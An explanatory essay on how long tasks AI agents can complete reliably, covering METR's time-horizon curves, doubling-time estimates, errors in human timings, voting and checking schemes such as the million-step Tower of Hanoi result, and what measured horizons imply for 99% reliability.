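The Weibull curve has a separate parameter for each kind of gain. Raising its scale multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which moves the whole curve toward longer tasks. Lowering its fitted shape, κ, flattens the curve.

The table shows a hypothetical agent with a one-hour horizon and two possible successors, both with a four-hour horizon. One has four times the old agent's scale. The other has a flatter curve and does no better than the old agent on one-minute tasks.

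| | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent (κ = 0.6) | 94% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 3% | 9 minutes |
| Fewer failures at every length (κ = 0.6) | 97% | 88% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 36 minutes |
| Slower decline (κ = 0.45) | 94% | 82% | 69% | 50% | 27% | 19 minutes |

The two successors have the same 50% horizon, but we can distinguish them by the 80% horizon, which grows fourfold in one case and only about twofold in the other.

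METR finds that its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. In METR's log-logistic curve, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β, so the slope can't have changed much. Ord read Hamilton's Weibull fits similarly, since the shape parameter, κ, stayed near 0.6 as models improved.

A common slope also tends to predict left-out results better than separate slopes do. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry moved each model's slope toward the average and found that predictions improved the more he did this. Nguyen and Fithian then compared one shared slope with separate slopes on 12 measures, and the shared slope predicted better on 11. This doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, because each model's own slope is a noisy estimate and a shared one may predict better simply because it has less noise.

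Claude Opus 4.6 may well have the same slope as the other models, although its own fit suggests that its success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. Fitted with its own slope, it has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. With the shared slope, the horizons are a little over eight hours and about 95 minutes. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten a fitted curve this much.

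If only the scale changes in the Weibull formula, doubling the horizon multiplies the hazard at every length by 2^(−κ), which is one half if κ is 1 but about two thirds if κ is 0.6. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and κ is 0.6, the horizon grows tenfold in a year but the hazard falls only to a quarter of its earlier value, so failures on the tasks people already give to agents do not fall to a tenth.

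These curves compare different tasks, so a lower hazard may mean a model can do more of the tasks, not that it makes fewer slips within each one.

### Small gains per step, large gains in length

With a constant error rate, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the chance that a step is right if all earlier steps were. To double the horizon, a model has to raise its step accuracy from p to √p, which halves ln(p). The table starts at a step accuracy of 90% and doubles the horizon six times. The last two columns give the chance of getting every step right.

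| Step accuracy | Gain (percentage points) | 50% horizon (steps) | 5-step questions | 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | – | 7 | 59% | 0.003% |
| 94.9% | 4.9 | 13 | 77% | 0.5% |
| 97.4% | 2.5 | 26 | 88% | 7% |
| 98.7% | 1.3 | 53 | 94% | 27% |
| 99.3% | 0.7 | 105 | 97% | 52% |
| 99.7% | 0.3 | 211 | 98% | 72% |
| 99.8% | 0.2 | 421 | 99% | 85% |

Each doubling of the horizon needs about half the accuracy gain of the one before, so scores on a benchmark of five-step questions would seem to level off in the lower half of the table. They rise by about 3 points, then 1.6, then 0.8, while the horizon grows eightfold. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gain of 0.8 points is hard to tell from chance. If the answer key is also wrong on 2% of the questions, a perfect model scores only 98%. The last model in the table would already score about 97%, so all further doublings of its horizon together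 could add less than a point.

Early progress barely shows on a benchmark of 100-step tasks. Two doublings raise the score from almost zero to 7%, and the next two raise it to 52%. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the models had suddenly acquired a new ability.

The formula shows how much accuracy a doubling requires, but it doesn't explain why developers should keep halving the error rate at regular intervals.

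### Why the error rate might keep halving

One explanation treats the time a task takes a human as a rough count of its subtasks, the separate things an agent has to know or work out. On this view, subtasks come from a large pool, longer tasks have more of them, and the hazard is the share of the pool that the agent can't yet do. An agent that can do 98% of the pool has an even chance of completing a task with about 34 subtasks, and one that can do 99% has an even chance with about 69.

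The missing share would halve at regular intervals if developers increase training data (text and practice on tasks) exponentially and the share falls as a power of the amount of data. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, quadrupling the data halves the share and doubles the horizon. Developers who quadruple the relevant data every seven months would then double the horizon every seven months.

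This account fits the finding that an agent's repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail, since an agent that can't do a necessary subtask will fail every time. But the power law is a guess, and the simplest version implies a constant hazard across tasks, which Hamilton's fits contradict. It also leaves out the gains from letting a model reason for longer.

If the account is right, growth should slow when developers can no longer increase practice at the same rate, and gains in one kind of work should carry over only weakly to others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some evidence on the second point. It examined four measures of progress and found a clear speed-up in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where practice is easy to generate because a computer can check the answers. On the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts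 to submit working code without tools, the trend remained linear, though Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of earlier data for this measure.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. The horizon grew faster for later models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would multiply the horizon by ten each year.

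Changes to METR's tasks also affected the trend. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of long ones from 14 to 31. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth per year from tenfold to seventeenfold. The models were the same, so this change came from the measurement. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

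Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described even the larger suite as nearly saturated in March, when the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite took a person more than 30 hours, so the data gave little evidence of where the top of the curve lay.

The November update therefore added tasks that take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is 4.8 doublings of about 4.2 months each. That is reasonably close to 3.6 months, although the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

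The 27-hour time horizon does not apply to work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

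Data from companies' own work may also give a lower figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that METR-style 80% horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those based on internal data from OpenAI and Google, respectively. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The comparison is indirect because Naam converted scores on another index into METR horizons, but an error in that conversion would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

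It is unclear whether growth is still speeding up. For the three measures that accelerated, Epoch AI got the best predictions from two straight trends, one for models that reason before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. This would mean that growth sped up once and then became steady again. However, several curves that keep accelerating predicted the data nearly as well. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, likewise found four growth curves that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

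The choice of threshold can change the horizon's growth rate even more than the choice of tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human success curve. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Most of that difference can come from the slopes of the two curves. People's success falls more slowly with length than agents' does, so the curves meet at a shallow angle and a small shift in the agents' curve moves the crossing a long way. If the slopes are βₐ for agents and βₕ for people, the crossing moves βₐ/(βₐ − βₕ) times as fast as the agents' horizon on a logarithmic scale. A human slope 72% as steep as the agents' gives a factor of 3.6, about the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9. The faster doubling can therefore occur without faster improvement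 in the models. Its rate also depends heavily on the human slope, which METR's pooled timings measure poorly.

### What a doubling means in difficulty

Every doubling of the time horizon covers the same distance on METR's chart, but one doubling can require much more improvement than another. To measure that improvement, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system from which systems succeeded at which tasks.

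The conversion curve described earlier is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. When a model's horizon grows from 4 minutes to 15, its chance of success barely changes on tasks of any length, whereas the same proportional increase outside the flat range brings a clear gain.

The bend mostly affects GPT-4-era models. The new curve substantially changed the estimates for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

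They also rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's chart, and the scores then matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Because that happens to be roughly true over the whole suite, its method seems to recover ability quite well even where the minutes on the axis are misleading. So the steady rise in the chart probably reflects a steady rise in ability on these tasks.

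The straight line may not continue beyond 30 hours. Longer tasks could be hardly any harder for AI than 20-hour ones, or much harder, and then going from 27 hours to 54 would not represent the same gain in capability as going from one hour to two. Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on questions about videos, where human time had little relation to AI success, and a broad study of labour-market tasks with a similar result.

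### Errors in the human timings

The scale also depends on how accurately METR knows the time each task takes a human, and some of its times are plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote a task for METR's main set of software tasks (HCAST), points out that the dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

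Barry could not remove such errors, so he estimated their effect on the horizons by adding more. He multiplied the human times by random factors, refitted the curves, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated that relationship back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is rough, and the added errors had no effect in some simulations but more than doubled the horizon in others.

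The correction also brought the horizon estimates from different curves closer together. With the shared slope, it lowered the same model's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, and the Weibull curve gave 6 hours 49 minutes. Much of the earlier disagreement apparently came from the curves' differing sensitivity to errors in the timings.

Barry found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Errors that inflate only the newest horizons make growth look slightly too fast. An increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 12 hours is about 7.5 doublings. Replacing the 12 hours with 7 hours 38 minutes would remove about two thirds of a doubling and make the average doubling time between those two models about 10% longer.

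A late November 2026 reanalysis of the timings reached a similar conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the small number of people who timed each task, the guessed times and the attempts in which people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons were less stable, and their intervals became 14% wider. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. This is the opposite direction from Barry's correction, so the two could partly cancel. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

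Such an error doesn't change the growth rate, which depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, every horizon is too, and those ratios stay the same. At the latest pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR might, for example, have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but a typical professional would need 32 hours for tasks recorded at 16. Models that appeared to go from one hour to 16 would have made five doublings instead of four, and an estimated doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the published data and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

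## Can splitting, checking and voting keep errors from accumulating?

A system built around a language model can be far more reliable than one uninterrupted run of the model, as long as repeated attempts at a step don't keep producing the same mistake. In November 2025, researchers reported a system that asked a small model for one move of a puzzle at a time, chose each move by vote, and completed more than a million moves without an error. But the puzzle suited this method unusually well, and on a similar puzzle, voting failed completely once a few steps were too hard for the model.

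A program around the model can split the task into parts, ask the model for each part several times, test the results and go back to an earlier state. The hazard of the whole system is then the chance that an error gets past all of these measures. Many agent programs already split tasks. *OneDayAgent* (2026), for example, turns a long everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks, each of which passes on only a short answer.

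### Voting on a single step

Suppose a model gets a step wrong with probability e, and a program asks it three times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, all three answers are wrong with probability e³ and exactly two are wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e). The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

If e is 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%, and the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times as much computation. The formula assumes that two wrong answers always agree. If they differ, there is no majority and the program can run the step again. Voting helps less as the error rate approaches 50%, and above 50% it makes errors more frequent. An error rate of 30% falls to 22%, but one of 60% rises to 65%.

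Correlated errors also shrink the gain from voting. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models them by giving all voters the same accuracy on each case and drawing that accuracy from a beta distribution. The table applies this model to three votes with an average error rate of 1%.

| Correlation between errors | Error rate after the vote | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 1,200 |
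| 0.1 | 0.29% | 240 |
| 0.5 | 0.84% | 82 |
| 1 | 1% | 69 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between errors removes about nine tenths of the gain in length. In the paper's data on trading signals from language models, the correlation was 0.96, and the majority vote was right 59.9% of the time. It would have been right 64.9% of the time if the errors had been independent.

### Why repeated attempts share their errors

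Errors on repeated attempts at the same step can be correlated even when the attempts are sampled independently, because some steps are harder than others. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the model fails 1% of the time on every step, or that it always fails on one step in a hundred and never on the rest. Voting removes nearly all the errors in the first case and none in the second. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that more votes only make the model's most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right.

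Repeating a vote can produce the same wrong answer. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a model planned workflows of several steps, and a vote chose among its plans. When the vote chose a wrong plan for Qwen3.5-9B, an independent second run chose the same one in 24 of 25 cases. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't seem to help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared such methods with a plain majority vote in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and found no significant improvement in any of them.

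Using different models to vote helps somewhat. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to questions. The paper assumes that each vote reflects a hidden score, and estimates how strongly these scores correlate. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes brought almost no gain. For open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

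At that level, even an unlimited number of voters leaves some errors. If all voters have the same accuracy p and the same hidden correlation ρ, the error rate of the majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 99% and a correlation of 0.6, this limit is 0.13%, more than four times the error rate of three independent voters.

A vote among different models can also be less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

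### A million steps without an error

Voting worked much better for Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and made a separate call for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call.

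For each move, the program kept sampling until one answer had k more votes than any other. The chance that the right answer wins is easy to derive if there is only one wrong alternative. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. The result is an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. If each vote is right with probability p, the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

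pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly. Requiring a lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

The cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. To keep the same overall chance of success, a task ten times as long needs an error rate per step ten times lower, and each vote added to the required lead divides that rate by p/(1 − p). The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows like s × ln(s). If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong and the target is a 95% chance of completing the whole task correctly, the lead must be three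 votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion.

This favourable growth depends on keeping the parts small. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. By the paper's formula, with a 1% error rate, asking for 1,000 moves per call instead of one would make a million-move task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Error rates rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's output had become confused. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues would have expected at most one or two such moves if errors were independent, but there were many more when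 these answers were kept.

Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model mistook the first disk listed for the top one. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing with further samples.

### Why the Tower of Hanoi was suitable

The model didn't have to find a plan, because the prompt included a rule for choosing each move. If the previous move had not involved the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move with another disk. Applying this rule requires only the current position and the previous move, so a fresh call loses nothing by not seeing earlier moves. A fresh call also avoids self-conditioning and the effects of a long context.

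Other features of the puzzle helped the voting. Each move has one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program can compare votes without judging whether two answers mean the same thing. The researchers could also compute the correct answers in advance, which let them measure the error rate on a sample of moves and use it to set the required lead. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Its errors were mostly random slips, unlike the shared misjudgements that Li and Hai found.

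Few long jobs meet these conditions. The state of a software project includes the code, the reasons for earlier choices and what the client wants, and two good solutions to a step may have no lines in common. Meyerson and colleagues tested only carrying out a given plan on the Tower of Hanoi, but they also tried a system that splits problems by itself and votes on how to split them. It multiplied five-digit numbers without errors and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. This is some evidence that the approach can work without a plan written in advance, although multiplication still has exact answers.

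### A few hard steps

Splitting a task into single steps can fail even when the plan is known and the state is complete. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared the Tower of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a row of 2n + 1 cells have to swap sides. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As before, the prompt contained the strategy, and the model had to return each move and the resulting position.

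In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. When it made an error, the model had usually chosen the right move but copied the board wrongly, for example by leaving out one R in a long row of Rs. The next call included only the wrong board, so the model could not tell that a piece was missing.

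Voting can't repair a step where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives the model some context back. The program asks the model for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the attempts match. If they differ, it asks the model to write out eight steps in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the step already taken. Each remaining sequence predicts the disputed step, and the program counts these predictions as votes until one answer leads by three.

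The table compares LEAD with voting on isolated steps, which also required a lead of three.

| Model | Pieces per colour | Moves | Voting on isolated steps | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
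| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always failed the puzzle with 15 pieces per colour but almost always solved the longer one with 16. Length mattered less than whether the puzzle contained a step that the model usually got wrong.

Looking ahead helped because a step can be easier to get right when the model starts from an earlier position. At 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right in 50% of attempts when it started at that step, in 74% when it started one step earlier, and in all of them when it started two steps earlier. When predictions from different starting points were not combined, o4-mini's success rate at 13 pieces fell from 76% to zero.

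With o4-mini at 13 pieces, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. It also relies on disagreement between attempts to find the hard steps, so if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the program never looks ahead. This risk appeared with GPT-5.2 at 17 pieces, where Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial attempts to 70 to prevent wrong answers from passing unanimously. Different models had largely different hard steps, so a mixed group of models might reveal more of them.

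### Checkpoints and restarts

A checker can do better than a vote because it can pick a right answer in the minority. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a majority vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, but at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time.

A checker can also turn an intermediate result into a checkpoint, a tested state from which work can resume. Suppose an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour attempts a ten-hour task. Without checkpoints, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If a perfect test follows each hour of work and the agent can repeat a failed hour, each part takes two attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 20 hours. The chances of success no longer multiply, because after a failure the agent repeats only the work since the last checkpoint. In Zhao's chains of sums, restarting from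 a correct halfway value also brought the error rate back to that of a short task.

Real checkers miss errors. Take a task of ten stages in which the agent gets each stage wrong 5% of the time. Without a checker, it completes all ten correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Now add a checker that catches 90% of errors and has the agent redo the stage until it passes. On each attempt, the result is right with probability 95%, wrong but accepted with probability 0.5%, and rejected with probability 4.5%. A stage that has passed is therefore right with probability

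0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005) = 99.5%,

and all ten are right with probability 95%. The agent needs only about 5% more attempts, plus the cost of checking. The next table varies the checker and the number of stages.

| Checker | 10 stages | 100 stages | Attempts per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Catches 50% of errors | 77% | 7% | 1.03 |
| Catches 90% | 95% | 59% | 1.05 |
| Catches 90%, but also rejects 10% of right results | 94% | 56% | 1.16 |
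| Catches 99% | 99.5% | 95% | 1.05 |
| Catches 90%, but the agent repeats its error every time | 60% | 0.6% | 1.45 |

A checker that misses one error in ten lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of stages. False alarms mostly slow the agent down.

In the last row, the agent gets 5% of stages wrong on every attempt because they are too hard for it. The checker rejects these results nine times out of ten, but the loop continues until the checker misses the error, so the final success rate is the same as with no checker. A limit on attempts would help. After three rejections, the program can stop and ask a person instead of retrying until a wrong result passes as verified.

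The checker's errors may also be correlated with the agent's. Bay and Yearick note that few fields have a sound test such as a proof checker, and that even software tests can pass a wrong program. If the checker is another language model, it may miss the mistakes that the agent tends to make. Li and Hai's voters did this kind of checking, and their errors were strongly correlated even between models from different families.

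Redoing a stage also requires restoring everything the failed attempt changed, so a checkpoint is most useful just before an irreversible step.

### Are fresh agents at a disadvantage?

If the falling hazard in Hamilton's fits is real within a single task, splitting a long plan among fresh agents could make it less likely to succeed, because every handover would bring back the high initial hazard.

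For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a fitted shape (κ) of 0.6, the curve gives a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. If four fresh agents each did one hour of the task, the chance that all four would succeed is 0.5⁴, or 6%. Splitting the task therefore seems to cut the chance of success by more than two thirds.

The calculation fails if the curve comes from a mix of easy and hard tasks instead. In the earlier example, with half-lives of 10 hours for easy tasks and 30 minutes for hard ones, agents completed 59% of one-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. Splitting each four-hour task among four fresh agents would still give 38%, because the four parts of a task are either all easy or all hard. The fresh agents would complete 76% of the easy tasks and 0.4% of the hard ones, just as a single agent does. Raising the one-hour average to the fourth power gives only 12%, because it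 treats the difficulty of each part as independent.

If the hazard rises during a task, splitting the task among fresh agents works better than having one agent do it all. Suppose the within-task shape (k) is 2 and an agent completes the first hour with probability 90%. It then completes four hours with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, while four fresh agents working one hour each all succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%.

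Checkpoints can make splitting worthwhile even if the hazard really does fall. With a perfect test after each hour, the four one-hour parts in the first example take an average of two attempts each, or eight hours in total. Repeating the whole four-hour task until it succeeds takes about five attempts on average, or 20 hours if every attempt runs to the end.

All of these calculations assume that a fresh agent receives everything it needs. That was true in the Tower of Hanoi, where a short list described the whole position, but not in the earlier checksum task, where gpt-oss needed its past reasoning.

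## How long a task can an agent do with 99 per cent reliability?

Nobody has measured how long a task an AI agent can do with 99% reliability, and estimates from fitted curves vary widely. The best 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for public models is 27 hours. An agent with that horizon could have a 99% horizon of 23 minutes under one curve and less than 90 seconds under another. The answer also depends on whether the 99% is an average over many tasks or the success rate on one particular task.

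In a January 2026 note, METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, because failures matter a great deal and are hard to detect. A 50% horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter job.

A lower success rate can be enough when results are easy to check. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a test accepts every correct result and catches 96% of the wrong ones. Then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.04), or 99%, of the accepted results are correct. Such an agent could be given tasks at its 80% horizon if somebody else can do the ones that the test rejects.

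### Three curves through the same point

Solving each of the formulas for METR's data for task length gives the horizon at any success rate q. If h is the 50% horizon, the results are

constant hazard: h × ln(q)/ln(0.5)

log-logistic: h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

Weibull: h × (ln(q)/ln(0.5))^(1/κ).

If an agent completes 27-hour tasks half the time, a constant hazard rate implies that it can complete tasks of about 23 minutes with 99% reliability (27 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5)). A log-logistic curve with a slope (β) of 0.8 gives about 5 minutes (27 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.8)), and a Weibull curve with a shape (κ) of 0.6 gives about 84 seconds (27 hours × (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5))^(1/0.6)).

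| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8 h 42 min | 4 h 46 min | 4 h 5 min |
| 90% | 4 h 6 min | 1 h 44 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 98% | 47 min | 12 min | 4.5 min |
| 99% | 23 min | 5 min | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 min | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |

The two shapes are only illustrative. They are typical of fits to older models on METR's earlier tasks, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks may have a different shape. The 27-hour figure is also uncertain, but this matters less. If the human timings were systematically wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, the 5-minute figure would change to 2 or 12 minutes.

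The log-logistic and Weibull curves are close at 80% but diverge as the required success rate rises. At high success rates, dividing the allowed failure rate by 10 makes the horizon 10 times shorter under a constant hazard, about 18 times shorter on this log-logistic curve and about 46 times shorter on this Weibull curve.

When Ord compared Hamilton's Weibull fits with log-logistic ones, the Weibull 99% horizon was one twentieth of the log-logistic one, compared with a little over a quarter in the table. The gap depends heavily on the shape parameters. If β is 1.11, Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 in METR's older data, and κ stays at 0.6, the Weibull horizon is about one eighteenth of the log-logistic one.

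Ord notes that the data can't show which curve is right. On five-minute tasks, the log-logistic curve in the table implies a failure rate of 1.0%, and the Weibull curve implies 2.1%. Detecting such a small difference would take several hundred independent runs on tasks of about that length.

Agents may also fail a small share of tasks, however short the tasks are. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR tried a log-logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, because research suggested that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. This curve predicted results left out of the fitting about as well as the ordinary one did. With a β of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the ceiling would lower the 99% horizon from 5 minutes to about 2. There would be no 99.9% horizon, because the agent would fail at least one task in 200 at any length.

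METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. This holds in all three formulas as long as the shape stays the same, because the 99% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. But raising the shape parameter β only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9, would almost double the 99% horizon without changing the 50% horizon.

### What measured horizons imply

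METR publishes an 80% horizon alongside each 50% horizon, and the two together determine the slope of the log-logistic curve:

β = ln(4) / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and 25 minutes for 80%. The table extends GPT-5's curve and METR's two March 2026 fits for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99%.

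| Model and fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope (β) | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, own slope | 12 h | 70 min | 0.59 | 19 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 96 min | 0.84 | 2 min |

Using the slope of its own fitted curve, Opus 4.6 would have a shorter 99% horizon than GPT-5, although its 50% horizon is five times as long. This is probably because a few failures on easy tasks flattened the curve, not because the newer model is less reliable on very short tasks. METR refitted the curve with the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes, which would imply a 99% horizon of roughly 4 minutes instead of 19 seconds.

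A constant hazard predicts 80% horizons of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, but both models' measured horizons are shorter. This suggests that the 23 minutes in the earlier table is too optimistic. The evidence from GPT-5 is weaker because its figures predate METR's correction of the penalty on steep curves, and that penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons.

### Two meanings of 80% reliability

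An 80% horizon can mean either the task length at which an agent's average success rate over all tasks is 80%, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty. The two lengths can be very different because tasks that take people the same time vary so much in difficulty for AI.

Suppose that, at every task length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. Suppose also that the agent's success rate on typical tasks follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 2 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

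| Success rate | Horizon on a typical task | Horizon for average success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 1 hour | 10 min |

At 50% reliability, easy tasks raise the average success rate as much as hard tasks lower it. At 80%, easy tasks can't fully offset the hard ones, because the agent already completes nearly all of the easy and typical tasks. It still fails more than half of the hard tasks that take 1 hour 11 minutes.

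In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, Jonas Moss estimated the size of this effect in METR's data. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. This spread makes the 80% horizon for average success about a tenth as long as the 80% horizon for a typical task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon is about 0.8 minutes for average success and 21 minutes for a typical task.

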